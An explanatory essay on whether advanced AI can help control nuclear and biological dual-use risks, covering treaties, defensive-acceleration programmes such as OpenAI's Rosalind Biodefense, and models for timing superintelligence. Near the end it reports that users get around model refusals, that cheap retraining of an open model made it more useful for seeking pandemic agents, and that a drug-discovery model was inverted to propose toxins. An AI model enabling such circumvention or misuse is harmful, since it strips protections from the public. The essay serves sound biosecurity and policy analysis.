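# Whether advanced AI can help solve the global problems created by biotechnology and nuclear technology

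## Dual-use technologies and the bodies that control them

A dual-use technology is one whose knowledge, materials or equipment can be used for both peaceful and destructive purposes. Nuclear technology and biotechnology are the two best-known cases because the destructive uses of each could kill very large numbers of people. Reactors supply electricity and medical isotopes, but a country that can make its own reactor fuel also has much of the capability it needs to make a bomb. Research on viruses and bacteria leads to vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests, but some of the same knowledge would help someone make a disease more harmful. For more than half a century, governments have used treaties, inspections and trade limits to try to control the weapons while keeping the benefits. The newer question is whether advanced AI, meaning the strongest general AI systems of 2026 and their more capable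 successors, can make that job easier.

### Why the peaceful and military uses are hard to separate

The standard nuclear example is uranium enrichment. Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction. Only about 0.7% is uranium-235, a slightly lighter form whose atoms split and release energy. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5% uranium-235, and a weapon generally needs about 90%. Enrichment plants raise the share of uranium-235 by turning the uranium into a gas and spinning it in centrifuges. The heavier uranium-238 drifts towards the wall, and operators draw off the gas that is slightly richer in uranium-235 and spin it again.

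The same process can enrich uranium beyond 5%. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Uranium Enrichment* (2021), a fact sheet from an American policy group, a country that has mastered centrifuges can arrange them to produce either reactor fuel or the 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium needed for a bomb. Most of the work comes early, because the quantity left to process shrinks as enrichment rises. One tonne of natural uranium can yield 120 to 130 kilograms of power-reactor fuel or 5.6 kilograms of weapons-grade material, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*, a reference page from the industry's trade body. The Center estimates that a country that has reached 20% has already done about 90% of the work of producing weapons-grade uranium. Even weapons-grade uranium has a civilian use, because some research reactors use it as fuel to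 make medical isotopes.

Iran has material at both ends of this range. Its power reactor at Bushehr runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5%, while its stockpile includes 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Rafael Grossi, who heads the International Atomic Energy Agency, has warned that this would be enough for up to ten bombs if Iran chose to build them, but added that it does not mean Iran has one. Enrichment levels indicate what a country is capable of, but not what it intends to do. Iran has long insisted that its programme is peaceful, but the agency and Western governments hold that it ran an organised weapons programme until 2003.

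In biology, no measurement can show whether research is meant for a weapon. A team designing a vaccine against a fast-changing virus needs to know which mutations would let the virus escape the immune system, so that the vaccine still works when they appear. During the Covid-19 pandemic, researchers tested how large numbers of changes to the virus's spike protein affected immune escape, and they used AI models trained on protein sequences to predict it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), a review of the field, counts such work among the clear benefits of AI in biology. It also notes that weapons work and ordinary research often use the same materials and technology, which makes them hard for an outsider to tell apart. The list of mutations that helps one team design a vaccine might help another design a virus that defeats it. The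 two projects differ mostly in the purpose of the people doing the work.

### How the nuclear and biological problems differ

The material for a nuclear weapon has to be manufactured, usually in a plant that is expensive and hard to build. According to the World Nuclear Association, four companies from Russia, Western Europe and China had more than 99% of the world's commercial enrichment capacity in 2022. One American plant that its owner never finished had an estimated cost of $3.5 billion. Inspectors can also weigh the material. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses a measure called a "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount that might be enough to make one explosive device. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium containing at least 20% uranium-235), according to a copy of the agency's table on the website of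 the American nuclear regulator, the NRC. Much of nuclear inspection is therefore bookkeeping, in which inspectors check how much material came in, how much went out, and whether the remainder is still there.

Bookkeeping is much less useful in biology, because living things reproduce. A laboratory that holds a trace of a bacterium today can hold a great deal of it next week, so a missing gram would prove very little. The work fits into ordinary rooms and uses equipment that hospitals, universities and drug companies own. Chan and colleagues describe how laboratories can now buy custom DNA from commercial suppliers or make it on a benchtop machine, when making it once required specialised facilities. The software has also spread, and the review cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. The analysts who made that count examined 57 of the most advanced tools. Of those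 they classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open-source, so anyone can download and alter them.

The contrast between nuclear technology and biotechnology is real, but it can be overstated. A weapons programme does not need a commercial-scale enrichment plant, and centrifuges are economical in fairly small installations. Inspectors can also measure uranium only if they can reach it. In June 2025 Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that inspectors had never visited, and war broke out on the day they were due to go. The Associated Press reports that, as of November 2026, the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any nuclear material. Biotechnology, though cheap and widespread, can still be hard to use. Much laboratory skill is tacit, learned at the bench rather than from a text, and Chan and colleagues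 conclude that this, along with the physical work itself, remains a substantial barrier.

### The treaties and agencies

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, reproduced in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, is a bargain between the states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 and all the others that join. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to accept inspections, but keep an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. The nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer their weapons to others and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The treaty does not mention enrichment by name, so a state can develop much of the capability to build a bomb without breaking its promises, as long as it does not divert nuclear material or hide its activities.

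The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), based in Vienna, uses inspections, measurements and cameras to confirm that states have not diverted civilian nuclear material to weapons. These checks are called safeguards. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 checks in the field at over 1,300 sites, and by mid-2025 it had safeguards agreements in force with 191 states.

According to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, the convention has been in force since 1975, and its 189 member states undertake never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological weapons. Article I defines the ban by purpose and quantity rather than by a list of microbes. It bans agents that have no justification for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes" (text from the Nuclear Threat Initiative's online copy), so a laboratory may keep a deadly virus for vaccine work. The convention has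 no inspectors because attempts to add verification (checking whether a state keeps a treaty, by methods the parties accept) have failed. A member that suspects a breach can consult the others or ask the UN Security Council to investigate.

The bodies' resources differ widely. The Biological Weapons Convention's support office continues only if the members renew it at each review conference. It had four staff in 2023, according to the BioWeapons Prevention Project, which reports on the convention's meetings. Four people would be too few to inspect one country's laboratories, even if the members allowed it.

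Far more treaties and agencies govern nuclear technology than biotechnology, and many of them are under strain. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* reports that in 2026 the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty failed to agree on a final document at their five-yearly review, for the third time running. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, had expired that February. Just Security's *What Lies Ahead for Nuclear Technology and Security in 2026* (2026) takes the expiry as confirmation that half a century of arms control has largely broken down. The International Atomic Energy Agency is also short of money. An EU statement on its 2025 accounts put members' unpaid contributions at €124.2 million, nearly a third of what they owed towards that year's regular budget.

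### What AI can do in late 2026

General AI systems now write code, search and combine the scientific literature, plan experiments, and work as agents, programs that break a goal into steps, call on other software and act on the results. Chan and colleagues have gathered evidence of what these systems can do in biology. Claude, a general model from Anthropic, has designed new proteins that bind to a chosen target, and laboratory tests confirmed that they work. Researchers used Evo and Evo 2, two models trained on DNA, to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the resulting viruses were viable. On a set of tasks that included designing DNA fragments and programming a laboratory robot, every AI agent tested beat the median human expert. On biological problems that can be worked through at a computer, novices with AI help were about four times as accurate as novices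 with only the internet. The gains in hands-on laboratory work have been much smaller. In a randomised trial with 153 participants, access to AI did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete the tasks, though it helped a little with the intermediate steps. That trial used models from the middle of 2025, so it does not establish what a novice could do with the models of late 2026. No published study has shown an AI system designing a new human pathogen that somebody then built and tested. However, models built for beneficial purposes can also be used for harm. Researchers took a model built to find safe drugs, reversed its goal so that it sought toxicity, and within hours had tens of thousands of candidate poisons.

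### The five steps of managing a danger

An AI that is good at biology or coding does not necessarily make anyone safer. To see where AI might help, we can divide the work of managing a danger into five steps. People have to notice that something is happening (sense), work out what it means (interpret), choose a response (decide), carry it out (act) and find out whether it worked (check).

| Step | Nuclear material | A disease outbreak |
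|---|---|---|
| Sense | Inspectors weigh uranium and cameras film the store | A clinic sends in samples from patients with an unusual fever |
| Interpret | Analysts compare the measurements with the state's own declaration | A laboratory identifies the virus and estimates how fast it is spreading |
| Decide | The IAEA's governing board, or the Security Council, settles on a response | A health ministry declares an emergency |
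| Act | Governments negotiate, impose sanctions or tighten export controls | Health workers isolate patients and give vaccines or drugs |
| Check | Inspectors return and measure again | Epidemiologists see whether new cases are falling |

AI can help most directly with interpretation, which is largely a matter of finding patterns in data. It can also help with sensing, by making more signals worth collecting, and with some actions, such as designing a vaccine. Decisions are a harder case. According to the article in Just Security, AI tools could give military decision-makers faster analysis, but in a crisis people may trust the tools too readily, or the tools may amplify their worst assumptions.

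Improving one step can be of no use if another step fails or takes too long. The IAEA's guidelines call for it to verify highly enriched uranium like Iran's every month, but the agency has not been able to do so since June 2025. The EU (2026) noted in a statement to the agency's board that, for 2025, inspectors could draw no conclusion about material that Iran had earlier declared at several of its facilities. The process fails at sensing for a political reason, since Iran says that talks on inspections cannot go ahead while it is under threat of attack. Even software that read camera footage perfectly would not help without the footage. In an outbreak, the delay may come much later. A laboratory might identify the virus within a day, but patients would still have to wait for a vaccine to be tested, manufactured and delivered to clinics.

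### Four views of what AI changes

People who accept all of this still disagree about how much AI will matter and whether it will help or harm. Some argue that AI can favour defenders if governments and companies speed up protective technologies so that they arrive before the dangerous ones they counter, a policy called differential development. Others make the bolder claim that superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks, would end the danger altogether. Others fear that AI brings the danger forward by putting destructive skills within reach of more people before the protections are ready. Still others think that institutions set the limit whatever AI can do, because they mainly lack governance capacity: the legal authority, money, staff, access and political agreement they need to act on what they know.

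## The case that AI can give defenders the advantage

Better AI will help people who want to cause harm as well as people who want to prevent it. Those who think AI can favour defenders accept this and base their argument on timing. A remedy can prevent most of the harm if it arrives a year before the danger, but may be of little use if it arrives a year after.

The idea of differential development predates today's AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set it out as "differential technological development" in *Existential Risks*, a 2002 paper on threats to humanity's survival. He thought that even if a society could not block a dangerous technology for ever, it could still influence the order in which technologies arrive. In biology, he recommended promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics, while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. Vitalik Buterin,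 co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, took up a similar idea in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, calling it "d/acc", usually read as defensive acceleration. He wanted technologists to keep building quickly, but to favour technologies that make defence easier than attack, such as those for cleaner indoor air and early detection of outbreaks.

*AI Tools for Existential Security* (Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, 2025) applies this thinking to AI itself. The research organisation Forethought published the paper in March 2025, along with replies to likely objections in *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (Forethought, 2025). Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt describe their proposal as defensive acceleration for AI, with a narrower focus on the very worst outcomes. It draws on one half of Bostrom's idea, since they put much more weight on speeding up protective uses of AI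 than on slowing down dangerous ones.

### What the tools would do

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt claim that fast AI progress is the greatest source of existential risk today (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster). But they think certain uses of AI could help people get through this period safely, and they sort the most promising into three groups.

An AI forecaster with a strong track record could warn a government about a new technology before it arrived. If rival governments both trusted the forecaster, they might also come to expect the same things. Fact-checking systems could help people decide which sources to rely on. AI that helps with philosophy could help humanity avoid making a catastrophic moral mistake without noticing.

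Other tools, such as automated negotiation and monitoring that protects privacy, would help people cooperate when each side's incentives lead to a result that is worse for everyone. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt warn that a small group might use these tools to gain and keep power, and that technology for making promises binding would also make threats binding.

The other proposals target particular risks. In biology, AI could screen DNA orders so that nobody can order a new pandemic virus, or detect a spreading virus early enough to contain it. Cheap AI labour might also make some older methods more practical. For example, a contact-tracing app could analyse detailed information about each user and give personal advice about infection, which would take far too many people to do by hand. Outside biology, the proposals include using AI to automate research on AI safety and to protect powerful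 models from theft.

The three groups correspond to three things people have to do about any large danger: identify it, agree on a strategy and carry out the strategy.

### Why a few months could matter

Companies will build many of these tools anyway once AI is good enough, because customers will pay for them. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt therefore doubt that anyone could bring an important application forward by decades. For a fashionable or profitable one, the gain might be only weeks or months. For tools that few customers would pay for or few people have thought of, they think it could be many months or even years.

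They give two reasons why even a small gain could be valuable. When AI is improving quickly, a defender whose tools are built on models a few months old may be using much weaker technology than the latest models allow. A small gain could also mean that a remedy arrives before the danger instead of after it.

The dates in this example are invented. Suppose that on 1 March 2028 a technique becomes widely available for disguising a dangerous gene, so that the software DNA suppliers use to check orders no longer detects it. Suppliers could counter this with a new checking tool that predicts what a piece of DNA does instead of comparing it with a list. General AI models become good enough to power this tool on 1 September 2027. Developers need six months to assemble a set of test sequences, and suppliers need three more to install the tool. The tool would be in place three months before the technique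 becomes available if developers start on the test set in March 2027, but three months after if they wait for the models.

| Event | Test set started in September 2027 | Test set started in March 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| General AI models become good enough | 1 September 2027 | 1 September 2027 |
| The test set is ready | 1 March 2028 | 1 September 2027 |
| Suppliers have installed the tool | 1 June 2028 | 1 December 2027 |
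| The disguising technique spreads | 1 March 2028 | 1 March 2028 |

Nobody in this example made AI more intelligent. The six months came entirely from doing a slow job early.

The result depends heavily on the dates, though. The early start changes which comes first only if the danger arrives between December 2027 and June 2028. If the danger arrived in September 2028, the tool would be ready in time either way. If it arrived in June 2027, the early start would still help by shortening the unprotected period from twelve months to six, but the danger would come first. Installation time matters just as much. If suppliers needed nine months instead of three, the tool would arrive in June 2028 even with the early start, after the danger. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt similarly note in a footnote that a capability also has to come early enough for people to build the systems that depend on it.

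In biology, defenders who hope to get ahead of attackers may not have much time, because part of the danger may already be here. *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026), from the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, judges that large language models can now give meaningful technical guidance throughout the process of engineering a pathogen. Turning that guidance into a weapon still takes laboratory work, which the trial with 153 novices suggested remains a barrier.

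The argument applies less well to nuclear weapons. States have had them since 1945, so it is too late to build defensive tools before the weapons exist. AI could still help prevent another state from getting the bomb, or help detect violations sooner. The case for building defenses first is strongest where the dangerous capability is still some way off, which is more often true in biology.

### How to speed up one application

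Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest four ways to bring a chosen application forward without waiting for the whole field.

A shortage of good data often limits what AI can do. People can collect examples of the task they want AI to do, as the developers of the checking tool did, or save the working notes and conversations that scientists normally throw away. They can also write a benchmark, a standard test that scores how well a model does the task. A benchmark gives developers a target, and if a computer can do the scoring, a model can practise against it many thousands of times. But practice on one task may also improve a model at others. The ideal benchmark would have little of this spillover, although one with some spillover may still help the chosen task more than the rest.

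Developers can also build better scaffolding, the software around an existing model that might let it search a database, run an analysis and check its own answer. The next generation of models may make this work obsolete, but it could still be worthwhile if the temporary improvement came at a critical time or helped produce data that remained useful afterwards.

Computing power matters more as AI does more of the research. If AI agents can do much of the work on a vaccine or a sensor, whoever decides what the agents work on also decides which technologies arrive first. One proposal is therefore to persuade company leaders and governments, ahead of time, to reserve computing power for protective work.

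A health ministry might reject a good AI forecasting tool because the tool is hard to use, because nobody there trusts the supplier, or because patient data would have to leave the building. In such cases, a better interface, a trusted brand or stronger privacy technology could deliver the benefits sooner than a better model would.

The Forethought paper's practical argument for building protective tools is that people can start without permission. Slowing a technology down usually requires agreement, because if one company stops, another can take its place, but one capable team may be enough to speed something up. The appendices add that attempts to slow others down create opponents, while almost everyone will support a tool that protects people. The paper suggests that about 30% of people who work on existential risk should already be focusing on such tools, and that the right share could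 eventually exceed half.

The argument that defenders can act alone is persuasive about building a tool but less so about using one. One team can write the new DNA-checking software, but it protects nobody until suppliers install it, and a customer with bad intentions will look for a supplier that hasn't. An outbreak detector also needs hospitals to share their data and officials to act on the alarm.

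### What AI developers have done

Several AI companies have adopted the argument, and OpenAI has also adopted its vocabulary. In April 2026 OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model specialised for biology and drug discovery, which it offers only to organisations it has approved. At the end of May it announced a defensive programme around the model. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* presents the programme as "defensive acceleration".

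The programme lets selected agencies of the American government and its allies use GPT-Rosalind for public health and biodefence, including early warning, outbreak planning and the development of drugs and vaccines. It also lets outside developers apply for free access to build protective tools. *Rosalind Biodefense Program*, OpenAI's application page, invites universities, non-profits, government-affiliated groups and small or medium-sized companies to apply. Applicants have to explain how they will share their results and control access to the model. OpenAI gives priority to projects with a clear plan for public benefit.

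The first partners cover several stages of defence. Fourth Eon Biosecurity is developing software that checks DNA orders by what the sequence would do, much like the hypothetical tool above. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which belongs to the US government, is combining AI with supercomputer simulations to find and test possible countermeasures. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory plans to use GPT-Rosalind to screen altered enzymes faster, both for new treatments and to understand emerging threats. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, has access for its work on developing vaccines faster, including against Ebola.

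On 4 June OpenAI followed this with a broader plan, *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026). It commits the company to give trusted defenders access, speed up countermeasures, build early-warning systems, strengthen diagnosis and response, and measure whether these efforts work. The reasoning matches Forethought's argument about order, since OpenAI wants to build the strongest defences with trusted partners "before less responsible actors can use similar capabilities for harm". OpenAI can monitor the users it approves and withdraw their access. It also rules out any help with dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that could make a pathogen more harmful or contagious.

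OpenAI has promised to publish general findings from this work where they would not help an attacker. As of early December 2026, a search for the programme's results finds launch coverage and product updates, but no study of whether a partner detected a threat sooner or developed a countermeasure faster. Six months is a short time for laboratory research, so the lack of a study is weak evidence about whether the programme will succeed. Until results appear, the partners' descriptions remain statements of what they intend to do.

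OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* reports that an updated version of the specialised model scored slightly higher than GPT-5.5, the company's general model at the time, on medicinal chemistry problems (27.5% against 25.1%) and long genomics tasks (21.6% against 20.4%). The gap was wider on questions about real laboratory procedures (63.2% against 55.8%). OpenAI has since moved on to GPT-Rosalind-6, so these scores don't show the limits of what its models can do. But the small differences suggest that most of the specialised model's skill came from general AI progress. If approved defenders have an advantage, it probably comes more from restrictions on who can use the model than from its specialised abilities.

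In *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access*, an article for the trade publication R&D World, Buntz (2026) identifies an experiment with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks as OpenAI's most concrete public result in a physical laboratory. In February, the two companies reported that an automated laboratory directed by GPT-5 had cut the cost of making proteins outside living cells by about 40%. Buntz notes that the saving reflects the whole system, including the robots and the people who prepared the samples. Cheaper proteins could help in making countermeasures, but the experiment did not test biodefence.

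Other developers have started similar work. In July, Google DeepMind (2026) and its sister company Isomorphic Labs announced a programme to use AI to prevent, detect and respond to biological threats. Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) reports that the company had formed more than 15 partnerships over the previous year. In October, the British government launched an AI Biosecurity Lab with up to £300 million in public funding and company commitments, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). Tech.eu's *UK government launches AI Biosecurity Lab to tackle emerging biological threats* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are among the funders. With these programmes, defensive AI has far more money and attention than it had in March 2025, when Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt called it undervalued.

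### Objections

A special effort to build useful tools might achieve little if they would arrive anyway. Companies could build them without help, or next year's models might quickly do what took a team this year to build. In its appendices, Forethought accepts that this will often happen and that large, lasting gains are unlikely. It replies that markets can take a year or two to catch up, and that a temporary lead is enough if it comes at the right moment. It also recommends choosing work that the market neglects or that AI will be slow to automate, such as experiments that have to wait for living things to grow. Biodefence fits this advice well because few customers will pay for protection against an outbreak that has not happened, and AI cannot finish a six-month animal study in an afternoon.

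A more serious worry is that work on defensive tools speeds up AI in general and so brings the dangers forward. Forethought argues that the size of this effect depends on the tool. Negotiation software, for example, is far from the core of AI research, so it should have very little effect on the overall pace. It might attract investment to AI, but it might also draw talented people away from more central work. Where the effect is larger, as it could be for tools that automate research, Forethought would weigh it against the benefit of having the tool sooner. It estimates neither, so a reader who fears faster AI progress could accept this method and still reject many of the projects.

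In biology the spillover can be more direct, because some skills, such as predicting immune escape, help attackers as well as defenders. OpenAI responds by restricting access, which can give defenders a lead. That lead lasts only until somebody else releases a comparable model without restrictions, and OpenAI expects these capabilities to keep spreading. The lasting benefit therefore depends on whether defenders use the time to put in place protections that will still work afterwards, such as better screening, stockpiled equipment and cleaner air.

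AI companies also have an obvious interest in the claim that the answer to dangerous AI is more AI, because it gives them a reason to keep building and helps them win customers. OpenAI now sells GPT-Rosalind at published prices, and Buntz lists a $200 million pilot with the Defense Department among the company's other government business. Days after the launch, the Miami Herald (2026) asked whether rival programmes would turn pandemic preparedness into the next race for government contracts. This commercial interest doesn't make the argument wrong. Forethought made it before these programmes existed, and OpenAI is giving some defenders the model for free. But most of the evidence that the tools work has so far come from the companies, and it should come from people who do not sell them.

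Cybersecurity is an early comparison because defenders there have already used strong models on a large scale. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to a powerful model so that they could find flaws in important software before attackers did, and they found many. Yet when Anthropic (2026) launched a larger defensive programme in October, it acknowledged that cyber risk had not yet fallen enough. Finding a flaw had become easier than ever, but somebody still had to confirm it, write a fix and persuade everyone who used the software to install it.

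## Whether superintelligent AI would end the danger or bring it forward

The tools described so far only help if people install them and act on the results. Some writers think superintelligence could do much more, designing vaccines and detectors faster than anyone could design weapons and helping governments settle the rivalries that make nuclear war possible. If they are right, each year without superintelligence leaves humanity exposed to dangers that AI could have removed. Critics answer that AI will speed up dangerous biology long before it can protect everyone from the consequences.

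The hopeful argument depends on the superintelligence being aligned, meaning it reliably does what people intend. An unaligned one could itself destroy humanity. Delaying superintelligence therefore has a benefit as well as a drawback, because it gives researchers more time to work out how to build it safely.

### The cost of waiting

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a bypass operation. The patient will probably survive any given day, but the daily risk adds up. The operation is much riskier than a single day of waiting, but if it succeeds, the patient gains many years of better health. It may be worth waiting for a more skilful surgeon, though not for too long. The disease stands for everything that already kills people or threatens civilisation, including new technologies other than AI,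 whose dangers Bostrom expects to grow. An aligned superintelligence could help leaders foresee the likely results of their largest decisions, avoid war and counter new biological weapons.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) adds an argument about the order in which dangerous technologies arrive. It relies on estimates from *The Precipice* (2020), in which the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years at 1 in 10 from unaligned AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. These are his personal judgements, since there is no record of such catastrophes to count.

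Suppose that superintelligence comes first and carries Ord's 1 in 10 risk. Humanity then has a 90% chance of surviving, and the aligned superintelligence deals with everything else. If the other new technologies come first, humanity has to survive those as well. Ord's figures for engineered pandemics, unforeseen technologies and a mixed group of other human-made dangers together come to about 8%, which would lower the chance of surviving them all to about 82%. This large difference assumes that the risk from AI stays at 1 in 10 however early people build it. Rushing would leave less time for safety research, which could cancel the benefit.

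### A formula for the trade-off

Let r be the chance, each year, that something other than AI causes an existential catastrophe. Let a(T) be the chance that superintelligence causes one if people build it T years from now. If an aligned superintelligence would remove all the other risks, humanity's chance of survival is

(1 − r)^T × (1 − a(T))

The first part is the chance of getting through T years of waiting, and the second is the chance that the superintelligence then turns out well. One more year of waiting multiplies the first part by 1 − r and replaces a(T) with a(T+1). The extra year improves the odds if

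a(T) − a(T+1) > r × (1 − a(T+1))

The left side is how much safer AI becomes in a year. The right side is the chance that another disaster strikes in that year, counting only the cases in which AI would have gone well.

Ord's figures for engineered pandemics and nuclear war come to about 3.4% over a century, or 0.035% a year if spread evenly. We can take his 10% for AI as the starting value of a, although he meant it for the whole century and assumed a serious effort to make AI safe. Waiting a year then helps if it lowers the risk from AI by more than about 0.03 percentage points, from 10% to 9.97%. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* guesses that a year of safety research lowers it by a full percentage point, about thirty times the reduction needed. On these figures, the risks of engineered pandemics and nuclear war are no reason to build superintelligent AI sooner.

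Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), which analyses the same trade-off, points out that a constant background risk would eventually destroy humanity, so at some point deploying even a dangerous superintelligence becomes better than waiting longer. In one of Binder's examples, the risk from AI falls by a tenth of its value each year. The table applies that rate to a starting risk of 10%, with four values of r.

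| Yearly risk from other causes (r) | Where the figure comes from | Risk from AI at which waiting stops helping | Years of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.035% | Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and nuclear war | 0.35% | 32 |
| 0.09% | All of Ord's estimates except AI | 0.9% | 23 |
| 1% | An invented figure for a government that fears its own destruction | 9% | 1 |
| 2.5% | One person's yearly chance of dying, with 40 years left on average | 20% | 0 |

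The government in the third row would accept about ten times the risk from AI that the second row allows for humanity as a whole. Binder concludes that a new safety technique could therefore make superintelligence just safe enough for a frightened government to build, while leaving it far too dangerous for everyone else.

The fourth row helps explain why Bostrom favours a much shorter wait than these sums imply. He counts ordinary deaths, about 170,000 a day, because he thinks superintelligence could cure disease and ageing. In his simplest comparison, people choose between launching it immediately and never having it. If success raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, launching would lengthen the average life as long as the chance of killing everyone was below 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. When he adds the option of waiting for safer AI, the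 best delay is usually a few years at most. Under many sets of assumptions, he recommends developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full use.

Bostrom says that this analysis considers only people alive today and leaves future generations for later work. His conclusion depends mostly on that choice. Someone who mainly wants humanity to survive should use a value of r closer to those in the first two rows, and will usually want to wait much longer. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for speed abhorrent in present circumstances. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, would set the value of a close to 1. The right side of the inequality is then close to zero, and nearly any progress on safety justifies waiting another year. *Isn't the danger from smarter-than-human AI a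 distraction from other issues?*, a page on the website for their book, accepts that nuclear war and bioterrorism are real threats, but adds that nobody is investing tens of billions of dollars in superviruses.

All of these inputs are uncertain. Ord warned that his figures could easily be three times too high or too low. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* finds even that range surprisingly narrow, and the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the biological estimate in *Exaggerating the risks* (2023). But tripling the figure for engineered pandemics would raise the necessary gain in AI safety to only about 0.1 points a year. The pace of safety research matters more, and no data support the guess of one point a year. If a year of research gained only 0.02 points, even Ord's original figures would favour building superintelligence at once.

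The formula also leaves out most of what people fear about nuclear weapons. Ord's figure for nuclear war is low because he knew of no scientifically established way for an all-out war with current arsenals to cause extinction. A war that killed hundreds of millions of people would be a historic disaster but not an existential one. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a later update, Ord judges that nuclear risk has risen since he wrote the book because of the war in Ukraine, the prospect of a new arms race and a collapse in funding for arms-control work.

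### How AI could raise the biological risk

So far r has been a constant, which assumes that AI progress has no effect on the other dangers. *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this assumption is the mistake in the case for hurrying.

The essay gives two modest reasons to doubt that AI companies can solve the problem by training their models to refuse dangerous requests. Users keep finding ways around the refusals, and even if the leading company prevented this, one of its competitors probably would not. The essay's main argument would hold even if every model refused. AI speeds up science in general, and someone would need general biological knowledge to create a pathogen capable of killing everyone. According to the essay, no scientist can do this today, however skilled or malicious, but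 humanity would probably learn enough within a hundred years even without AI. If AI compresses that century of progress into a decade, a malicious scientist could have the necessary knowledge by 2036 without asking an AI for help.

The physicist Michael Nielsen makes a similar argument in a talk on superintelligence. Quantum mechanics led to much of modern medicine and electronics, and also helped lead to nuclear weapons. Nielsen doubts anyone could have had the benefits without the danger. He concludes that aligning individual AI systems does not solve the problem, because the danger comes from the power that deep understanding gives to whoever has it.

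We can include this in the formula by letting r rise as AI becomes more capable. Suppose Ord's 1 in 30 risk from engineered pandemics comes from a century's worth of biological progress, and AI compresses that progress into ten years. The total risk is the same, but the yearly risk is ten times as high, and r for biology and nuclear war together rises from 0.035% to about 0.34%. If the risk from AI again starts at 10% and falls by a tenth each year, waiting stops helping after 11 years instead of 32.

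This argument against rushing may also be a reason to rush, depending on what people delay. If they halt AI progress altogether, biology returns to its old pace and r falls back to 0.035%. If they keep improving the AI that does research and delay only the last step to superintelligence, each year of delay carries ten times as much risk as before. According to the essay, the biological danger is smallest if AI goes very quickly from being a good scientist to controlling the world, but then people have almost no time to make sure that it is safe.

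At 0.34% a year, cutting this dangerous period from ten years to five would avoid a risk of about 1.7%. That would be a bad trade if the five lost years of safety research would have lowered the risk from AI from 12% to 10%. Speeding up AI as a whole might also make the period start sooner without shortening it. The essay is therefore convincing on its central point, that the biological danger is a poor reason to accelerate AI, but its stronger claims are harder to accept.

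### How much knowledge helps an attacker

The essay moves quickly from knowing how to make a terrible pathogen to a serious chance that somebody will make one. Many people already have advanced biological training, and almost none of them use it to attack anyone. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that the United States alone awards nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in the biological and biomedical sciences. Yet the country's deadliest modern biological attack is the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people.

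One explanation for this record may be that hardly anyone with the skill to cause a catastrophe wants to, in which case giving more people the skill adds a little risk with each person. Another possibility is that some people want to cause one but can't manage it, in which case constant expert advice from AI could make a large difference. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the 1990s, is evidence for the second explanation. Nielsen describes how it recruited more than 10,000 people, some with scientific expertise, and ran programmes to develop chemical and biological weapons. Its attacks killed dozens of people, far fewer than its leaders hoped. Such groups are rare, but each one would be a greater concern if better AI were available.

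Tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that AI has considerably weakened the knowledge barrier. Wiblin (2026) reports that AI models scored 45% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical troubleshooting questions that experts normally answer from experience, while leading virologists scored 22% in their own specialities. Anthropic also found that biologists with doctorates did meaningfully better on weapons-relevant tasks with AI help, and that the improvement grew with each generation of models.

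These results are consistent with the trial of 153 novices, in which AI did not significantly improve laboratory work, because a written test measures the quality of advice rather than whether someone can carry it out. People who already have laboratory training may therefore gain the most from today's AI. They are a much smaller group than the general public, but they need less help. The gap between written and practical results could narrow as models improve.

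Safeguards reduce this help only where they stay in place. Nielsen cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that retraining an openly available model for a few hundred dollars made it far more useful to someone seeking a pandemic agent. Companies can monitor and block users on their own servers, but not people who download the model and alter it.

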